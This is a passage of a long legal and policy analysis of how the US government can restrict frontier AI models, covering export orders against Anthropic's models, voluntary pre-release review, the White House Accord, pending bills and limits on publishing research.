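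A control on the weights themselves would have a much stronger legal basis. Giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, so the order was easiest to defend as it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that the employees shut out could include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted, at least for Mythos 5.

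### The exclusion for published software

The export regulations exclude published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exclusion. The exclusion fits Mythos 5 poorly, because only selected partners could use that model. Applying it to Fable 5 is also a problem, because the public could use that model but could not download it and pass it on, as people can with an open-weight model.

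The exclusion also conflicts with Anthropic's argument that customers receive no software when they use a model. If that is right, it is hard to argue that Anthropic published the software by giving them access. If access does count as receiving software, the government is closer to showing an export. A lawyer could make the two arguments as alternatives, but the one about access is stronger and covers both models.

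### The best case for the government

The government could defend the order by arguing that access to a model can gradually transfer the technology through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and others of copying its models this way.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the possibility of distilling a model should not make every use of it a release. It draws an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote.

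The comparison is helpful but doesn't settle the matter, because the rule excludes object code by name and no similar exception protects a model if a court decides that the model is technology. Distillation may also be much easier than reconstructing source code. The larger problem for the government is that a rival needs many answers to distil a model, so the distillation argument would support limits on suspicious bulk use but gives little reason to stop one engineer from asking one question. It also has little to do with the bypass that led to the order.

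Rozenshtein offers a better argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyber attacks. If a foreign user gets instructions from Fable 5 for building such software, those instructions could be controlled technology. They would also clearly have been released, because the user receives them.

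This argument fits the danger officials described, but it supports a narrower order than the one they issued. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick named the models rather than any type of answer, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help someone develop. The bureau has said that potential access is not a release, and answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use the word "required" where the statute uses "necessary", so the government would also have to show that the information is "required".

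To justify a total ban on this basis, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably keep dangerous answers from foreign users. Rozenshtein recognises that this makes much of the legal question factual, and the two sides disagreed on the facts. If only certain answers are exports, the natural remedy is to stop the model from giving them to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic's new classifier did something similar, but for all users, by blocking the behaviour Amazon had reported.

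Sanctions law would not have been an easier route for the government. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers more kinds of dealings with foreigners than export law does, and the Treasury Department has already used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the Act protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this basis is even weaker than the one Lutnick used.

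### The published entry for model weights

The department had already tried controlling models through the published list. Its January 2025 rule added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained above a computing threshold. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and officials would by default refuse most applications outside a listed group of countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on certain American-controlled chips.

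Unlike the June letter, the entry specified in advance which models it covered. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less computing than the most powerful open-weight model, so the limit could rise as open models improved. A closed model built from a published one was also exempt if the extra training stayed under 10^25 operations or 10% of the training computing, whichever was higher. These exemptions avoided controls on closed models when a foreign rival could download something comparable, though computing is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

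The Commerce Department believed that no existing model met the threshold when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, so it was setting terms before it had a particular company in mind. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. It also told cloud companies to watch for customers based in certain places who wanted to rent computing power to train a covered model.

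The entry had little practical effect. On May 13, two days before the deadline, the department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw the bureau, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge the risk themselves, since the text was still in the regulations.

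The department formally removed entry 4E091 on November 19, 2026, in a rule mainly about chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The entry therefore still formally existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both describe the rule as already rescinded. Using it would have meant reviving a rule that the administration had publicly disowned. The entry also covered only the weights, so it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using either model over the internet.

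The department could publish a new entry for powerful models, or place them in the 0Y521 holding category while it works out the details. Either step would give developers notice and reduce the risk of singling out one company. The department would also need Congress to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act to have a secure legal basis for restricting foreign customers. The Act alone would not be enough, because it would cover remote access only to technology that the regulations already control.

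## Reviewing models before release without a legal duty

Officials can also slow a release by asking to see a model first. They don't need a statute that covers AI to ask, because the company has no legal duty to agree. But a company may treat the request as binding if it thinks the government could stop its sales by other means. OpenAI put off a public launch because officials asked it to, less than four weeks after the White House created its voluntary review on June 2, 2026.

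### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' advanced cyber abilities and a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count.

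A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that organisations defending critical infrastructure get the model early. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get access.

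Because the test is classified, developers can't determine on their own whether a model passes the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins says developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to ask the government. Linklaters, another law firm, warns that they may not learn the exact threshold until officials have made a decision. A company that wants to avoid a surprise therefore has to contact the government, which is the first step of the review.

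The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials can do under that section, and another part of the order preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, and Linklaters points out that a president can easily revise or repeal an executive order.

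The export order issued against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later probably didn't breach the disclaimer, although the order did more to stop a release than the preclearance the disclaimer rules out would have.

The largest developers supported the June order at first. Anthropic and OpenAI each called it an important step, and Google also welcomed it, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it too, but said the administration was belatedly rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

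### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details. In September, a coalition of groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask for the full text, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules for advanced models.

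In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework prevents such sharing, a company that joins the American review may have to give up testing by foreign governments.

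Officials have good reason to keep the test secret, because its contents could show attackers what the NSA worries about. But they could publish how long each stage lasts, who chooses the partners and how a company can object, since these procedural details wouldn't reveal any test questions. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether competing companies are treated alike.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

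OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

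OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each customer or merely received a list. Altman's post is clearer evidence of pressure because it shows that the request changed what the company did.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had therefore delayed the launch by about twelve days. The phrase "the green light" suggests that OpenAI needed permission, but it was the reporter's wording.

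On the day GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick partly lifted the order against Anthropic. Both companies were then supplying their newest models to a limited group known to the government, although only Anthropic was under a legal order. OpenAI had an easier time because it was holding back a product that customers did not yet have, while Anthropic had been forced to withdraw two that customers were already using.

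### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs the equivalent of a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. Officials set the standard that a model must meet, influence who gets it early, and decide when the public can have it. The center accepts that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together the steps work like one because the export order showed other companies what could happen to them. Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the Lawfare article, so the two should count as one argument.

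A company might agree to a request that it could legally refuse because losing a few weeks of sales is much better than having to shut down a model worldwide. Refusing would also put it in conflict with a government that has several powers to choose from. But a company that agrees has no order to challenge in court.

There is less evidence that OpenAI agreed out of fear. The company had welcomed the voluntary scheme before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, and it may have shared some of the officials' concerns. One delayed launch also can't show how the government would treat a company that refused. If a developer turned down a request and released its model without suffering for it, the case for calling this licensing would be much weaker.

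The center also worries about abuse, such as officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. It does not claim that either has happened, but these possibilities are a good argument for publishing the rules, because outsiders would have trouble detecting such favouritism under a secret framework.

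The center's complaint is mostly about procedure. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

The administration argues that a light, cooperative process keeps American companies ahead. Shortly before the June order, the former AI czar David Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. In September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

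The events of the summer partly support this case. Agencies finished the framework in about two months, and GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks of its preview. By early December, Congress had not passed any of the main proposals for a binding rule. A voluntary scheme can also change as quickly as the models do. But the administration's case for speed gives no reason to keep the terms secret.

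### The White House Accord

President Trump made a broader agreement with the industry on September 29, when executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had ordered federal agencies the same day to call AI "super intelligence." According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities with strong internal controls and dedicated teams, work with independent auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams.

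The companies said they would work to keep their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. It seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

Officials examine a model themselves under the June framework, while under the accord the company and an auditor it hires examine it. None of the accord's reported terms requires the company to get government approval before release. The accord may therefore reveal more about how companies run their models internally, but it gives officials less control over when the public gets them.

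On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. It has 120 days to study the risks and recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

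At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. El Cronista found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, but the group's leaders have influence of their own. Emil Michael, for example, is a senior official in the department that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

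Clayton has compared the work to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve developed risk models together with the industry. The comparison supports cooperation, but bank regulators have legal power over the banks they work with, and the accord provides no such power.

The accord had no firm dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls would follow by January 31, 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must also draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the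 end of December.

These dates let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor does a good job. The News International calls the deadlines firm, but for one of the most important, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

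The meeting took place soon after reports of an AI breakthrough that might threaten older encryption. The White House said recent discoveries by AI companies did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The reported deadlines don't cover when a company should tell officials about such a discovery or whether it should delay publishing it.

### Proposals for a binding rule

Members of Congress have proposed replacing voluntary review with a legal duty, but they disagree about when the government should step in. The American AI Security Act would have officials examine every covered model before release. The FRONTIER Act and a draft by Anthropic would let companies release models without routine approval but let the government stop a dangerous one.

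Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release, and to do so again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader review than the cyber test in the June order.

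The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an overworked reviewer could let a dangerous model through as a result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in June about another proposal for mandatory testing, which also let developers release a model if the government's evaluator ran out of time. It concluded that the evaluator's capacity limits how strong such a review can be. The NSA would need enough staff to review several companies' releases at once, plus every substantial update.

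A full 60-day review could also use up much of the four to seven months defenders have before open models catch up on cyber tasks. Officials could avoid this by giving selected defenders access during the review.

The FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would rely mainly on private inspectors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their internal records. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

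The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Commerce Secretary can restrict the model's development, release or internal use only if the risk is present or impending.

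The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal courts in Washington.

The two representatives published an earlier draft of these safety rules on June 4. That draft gave no agency a veto over model releases, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill they introduced in July, after the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline, included the emergency power.

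Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

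Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since a minister's letter in June cut off its access to its own products. Requiring a judge's approval would still protect every developer from orders made without evidence. However, a model may do harm while the government prepares its case. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading companies has caused damage on the scale the draft describes. The power could still be useful, because the test is the risk of future damage.

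| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director designates models; developers choose whether to take part | Result on a classified cyber test | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The order creates no right to sue |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | First release or substantial change of a covered model | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None reported |
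| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days provisional; 90 days final, renewable | Quick hearing, then federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | None reported | The judge rules before any halt |

The proposals would have affected the June dispute differently. A review before release might not have prevented it, because the government had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have acted quickly, and a provisional order could have covered the full 18-day shutdown. But he would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. Under Anthropic's draft, he would have had to persuade a judge first, which would have been difficult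 with the evidence he had made public.

The FRONTIER Act might not prevent another order like the one in June. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick based his order on a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that export law still applied. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit the export power.

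None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The American AI Security Act was before the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. Anthropic's draft was still an early private document in November. Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On November 19, three House members released an outline for another bipartisan safety bill.

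The FRONTIER Act had been further along. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

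Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Its sponsors will probably still need Republican votes, because Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto a bill. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Losing Obernolte's support would therefore make a binding rule harder to pass.

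## Restricting what researchers publish

The proposals in Congress would let officials delay a model, but some advances spread as papers. If a researcher publishes a cheaper way to train models, every developer who reads the paper can use the method, even if no model is released. American officials have several ways to block such a paper. Most work only if the researcher has taken government money or applied for a patent, because courts rarely let the government stop other private researchers from publishing.

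### Agreements to hold results back

The mildest tool, which needs no law, is an agreement among researchers to withhold results. Physicists made one before the United States had a bomb project because they feared that Nazi Germany would use their work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, to build a weapon. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reportedly led the effort and was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940 (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025).

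The most important paper the physicists held back was probably one on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and ruled out graphite. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

The secrecy may have mattered a great deal, but only because of that mistake. The Germans could run the experiment themselves, but without the American paper they had no published result that would have shown them their error. An AI developer is less likely to stay wrong for years, because it can usually try a training method and see whether the model improves.

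The physicists also shared an enemy, whereas AI researchers compete with one another for jobs and credit and disagree about whether a foreign laboratory is a threat. An agreement among them to withhold results would fail as soon as one capable group published.

In the early 1980s the NSA tried voluntary review of American research on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders can't read them. Researchers could send the agency their papers before publication, and it could ask for changes, but they didn't have to submit papers or accept changes. Open research on encryption continued. By the 1990s the government was using export rules with criminal penalties against people who wanted to publish encryption software, which suggests that voluntary review had not given it the control it wanted.

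Officials can also ask journals to withhold parts of a paper. In the early 2010s, a Dutch team and an American team each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The request allowed some months for debate, but the board dropped its objection after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full.

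A request like that would be even less useful for most AI papers. Many AI researchers post their work online without waiting for a journal, so no editor can delay it. Leaving out details is also difficult when the advance is a short change to a training procedure, because the paper would have little content without that change.

### Conditions on research money

By default, the American government keeps unclassified basic research open. President Reagan set this policy in 1985 in a directive known as NSDD-189. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, the directive made national security classification the only mechanism for restricting basic research.

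Agencies don't always follow the directive. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers complained about growing limits on what they could disclose from unclassified work funded by the Defense Department. In June 2008 a senior official, John Young, told the department's agencies to stop imposing security restrictions on access to this research. He wrote that the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", which leaves room for exceptions. The directive itself is a presidential policy rather than a statute, so a president can replace it without Congress.

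The export rules' exemption for open research has never covered much of the most valuable AI work, because companies keep their best training methods secret. A university team can also lose the exemption, for instance by joining a company project that requires confidentiality.

A grant can have the same effect if the researcher accepts a term that lets officials block her papers, since they can then use the contract to stop publication. Because she is no longer free to publish, the export regulations can also cover her work, and she might then need a licence to explain a controlled method to a foreign student in her own laboratory.

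Grant terms that restrict publication are easier to defend in court than a ban, because the researcher agreed to them in exchange for money. But officials have to write them before the work begins, when nobody knows which project will produce something dangerous. If they put a veto over publication in every AI grant, they will burden much harmless research, and some of the best researchers may look for private money instead.

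### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent law gives the government a stronger power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which it can use even against people it has never funded. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

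There are three types of order. The lightest lets the inventor use the technical information widely and file for patents in certain countries, but controls any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. The second covers classified information, which the inventor must treat like any other classified material. The third, a general order, covers cases that fit neither description, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department. Each order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it for a year at a time for as long as it says the national interest requires.

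The inventor can petition to cancel or change the order, or for permission to tell particular people about the invention. The Patent Office passes the petition to the relevant defence agency, so the agency that wanted secrecy may well decide whether to end it. The Patent Office expects few petitions, about five a year to cancel an order and 20 to disclose an invention or change an order.

FAS counted 5,792 secrecy orders in effect in 2018, and its *Invention Secrecy* gives 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024. Two other sources, neither authoritative, give a newer total of 6,543: *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its date. The web page gives that total for 2025, with 102 new orders and 30 removed. Applying those changes to the 2024 figure gives exactly 6,543, so the newer total is probably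 right.

Most of these orders probably cover inventions in which the government already had an interest. *Your patent sucks* counts only 18 orders in fiscal 2025 on inventors whose work involved no government contract or other government interest. This may also explain why so few people petition, since a defence contractor whose only customer is the military loses little from secrecy.

Outsiders can't tell whether AI training methods are on the list of technologies that reviewers watch for. The criteria in use were still secret in 2018, and the most recent list the public can read in full dates from 1971. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on whether the government should also suppress patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security. An economic test would apply to a cheaper training method much more readily than a military test does.

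Inventors can claim compensation for secrecy orders. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 over an order on their invention and settled for $63,000 the next year. That would be a trivial sum for a method that saved AI companies hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, but one settlement is weak evidence of what another inventor could win.

The main weakness of a secrecy order is that it depends on a patent application. The Patent Office has nothing to act on if a company keeps its method as a trade secret, or if an AI researcher who cares more about credit than royalties posts a paper without filing for a patent. American inventors can't easily avoid an order by filing abroad first, because they generally need a licence from the Patent Office to do that.

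### Export licences for papers

Some governments have treated sending a paper to a journal as an export. During the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, the virologist who led the Dutch team, that he needed an export licence to submit his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. His employer then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government, but an appeal court set that ruling aside without settling whether such papers need a licence.

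The Dutch government therefore got its review, but the review did not stop publication. The case shows that a licence requirement can take effect at a useful moment, after a researcher has written up a method but before anyone else can read it. The case also left European researchers with little guidance on when they need a licence.

An American official would find this harder because of the exemption for open research, which an "is informed" letter can't override. Oddly, this means a researcher may need a licence to send a secret method to one colleague in Paris but not to post it publicly.

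The Commerce Department could try to narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations. It would then have to defend a licensing system for scientific papers in court, and the government had serious trouble defending its licensing system for encryption in the 1990s.

### Classification and information that is secret from birth

Ordinary classification covers information that the government produces or receives from its employees, contractors or other governments. Officials can classify an AI method developed in a military laboratory, but not one that a private researcher developed with private money.

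Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and information in it is secret from the moment someone creates it, no matter who or where they are. Under this doctrine, known as "born secret", a person who works out a weapon design from library books can break the law by describing it.

Mark and Scher think Congress could create something similar for AI. Under such a law, agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. Both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they consider classification a sound way to restrict it. They point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group has been widely reported to have one.

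Secrecy may explain only part of that record, as they acknowledge. The basic science behind the bomb was already public, and the enormous industrial effort required kept most countries from building one. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to nuclear material and better algorithms to nuclear science. By that comparison, a more efficient training method is worth protecting because it reduces how many chips a rival needs. But many companies around the world already own plenty of chips, and their researchers are looking for the same improvements.

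Classifying private AI research would also need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The agency would then have to keep its categories current in a field that changes within months, and Mark and Scher worry that normal rulemaking is too slow for this.

### What the courts require before they stop a publication

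Classifying a document does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, but the government still had to ask a court for a prior restraint, or ban before publication. The Supreme Court refused in 1971.

Under the test Mark and Scher take from this case, the government can impose such a ban only if it shows that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion rather than the Court's short ruling, so a later court could phrase the test differently. The test would still be hard to meet, and a general appeal to national security would not be enough.

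In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block publication of a magazine article. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print a piece by the activist Howard Morland that claimed to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from public sources, but the Energy Department argued that the information was "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it was created. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction. He reasoned that free speech could not protect information that could contribute to a nuclear war, because such a war could end everyone's ability to speak.

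While the injunction was blocking the article, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter describing the bomb, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had ruled. The decision is therefore a weak precedent, and it involved the most destructive weapon ever made. The case also shows that a court can do little to keep information secret when other people can assemble it themselves.

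An AI paper would be a much harder case for the government. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI on a comparable scale, and that a restraint would need hard evidence. The hacking abilities that testers measured in 2026 are stronger evidence than officials had then, but those abilities belong to finished models. A developer who reads about a new training method still has to gather data, train a model and get it to do something harmful, so the government would struggle to show that the damage from the paper was "direct" or "immediate".

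Mark and Scher expect courts to protect university research against a publication ban, and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly because it is commercial. This difference may rarely matter in practice, because a company can stop its researchers from publishing without going to court.

### Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules

The closest parallel to AI is a dispute that began in the early 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish online an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining how it worked. The rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence or face civil and criminal penalties, according to the news outlet SAN (2026).

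Bernstein sued, arguing that the licence requirement stopped him from teaching his own work and discussing it at conferences. A federal judge agreed that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the remaining limits on publishing were unconstitutional.

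The case never produced a final appellate ruling, although people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules again before the rehearing took place, and the lawsuit ended a few years later on a technicality. The government gave up most of its power over encryption while the case was pending.

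The appeals court ruling from that period that still stands, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), is narrower. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should also weigh what the code can do, especially for encryption.

Since then, courts have often upheld rules about software because of what the software does. Mark and Scher cite an engineer charged with exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, who argued unsuccessfully that code is speech. Judges have also upheld limits on files that help people make untraceable guns. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore exaggerates when it claims that courts have consistently given computer code strong constitutional protection.

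The government's burden in defending a rule depends largely on what the rule targets. A rule that targets the ideas or topics of speech must pass strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A rule that targets something other than the message, such as what a program does, must pass only intermediate scrutiny, so it must be substantially related to an important interest. A ban on papers about efficient training targets a topic and would face strict scrutiny. A court is more likely to treat a limit on distributing a file that can run cyber attacks as a rule about function.

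### Whether model weights are speech

A model's weights are further from ordinary speech than Bernstein's program was. Engineers discuss a training algorithm line by line, which nobody does with a trillion weights. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly give instructions to machines. Mark and Scher agree, comparing weights to object code, which in their reading the Bernstein panel declined to protect.

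Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a ban on sharing dangerous model weights would target what the weights enable rather than any message. If courts accept such limits for source code, they should accept them more readily for weights, because people can't read weights the way they read code.

Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models, because of how developers make them and what they make them from, are models of human expression and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", the category with the strongest protection. It concedes that this is contestable and accepts that governments can still regulate AI systems.

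Supporters also cite the interests of people who use the models. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the American technology policy group TechFreedom, argues partly from a right to information and partly from a right to editorial control. The Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it, so protection doesn't always depend on who is speaking. On this view, a person who downloads a model and uses it to write has an interest in the weights even if the weights themselves express nothing.

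The argument that restricting weights restricts users' speech seems stronger than the claim that the weights themselves are expression. A ban on printing presses would restrict speech even though a press is only a machine, and a ban on a widely used model could too. But because this argument protects weights only as a tool, a court could accept it and still uphold a limit on one dangerous model if people had plenty of others to write with.

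No court has decided whether model weights are speech. In June 2026, *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!*, in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the export order against Anthropic a prior restraint or a licensing system for "expressive systems". However, SAN noted that Legion's lawsuit over the order made no First Amendment claim. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Defense Department in a separate case, but the judge found only that the department had probably retaliated against the company for its views.

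The Commerce Department exempted open weights from its 2025 rule on policy grounds, judging that the benefits of letting people publish them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left the department free to change its mind, and a court might then have to answer the constitutional question.

### Adding speech protections to a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any scheme for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, though he accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution. If Congress leaves the protections out and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme just when officials need it. If Congress includes them and the court decides that weights are not speech, they will have required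 some extra time and paperwork.

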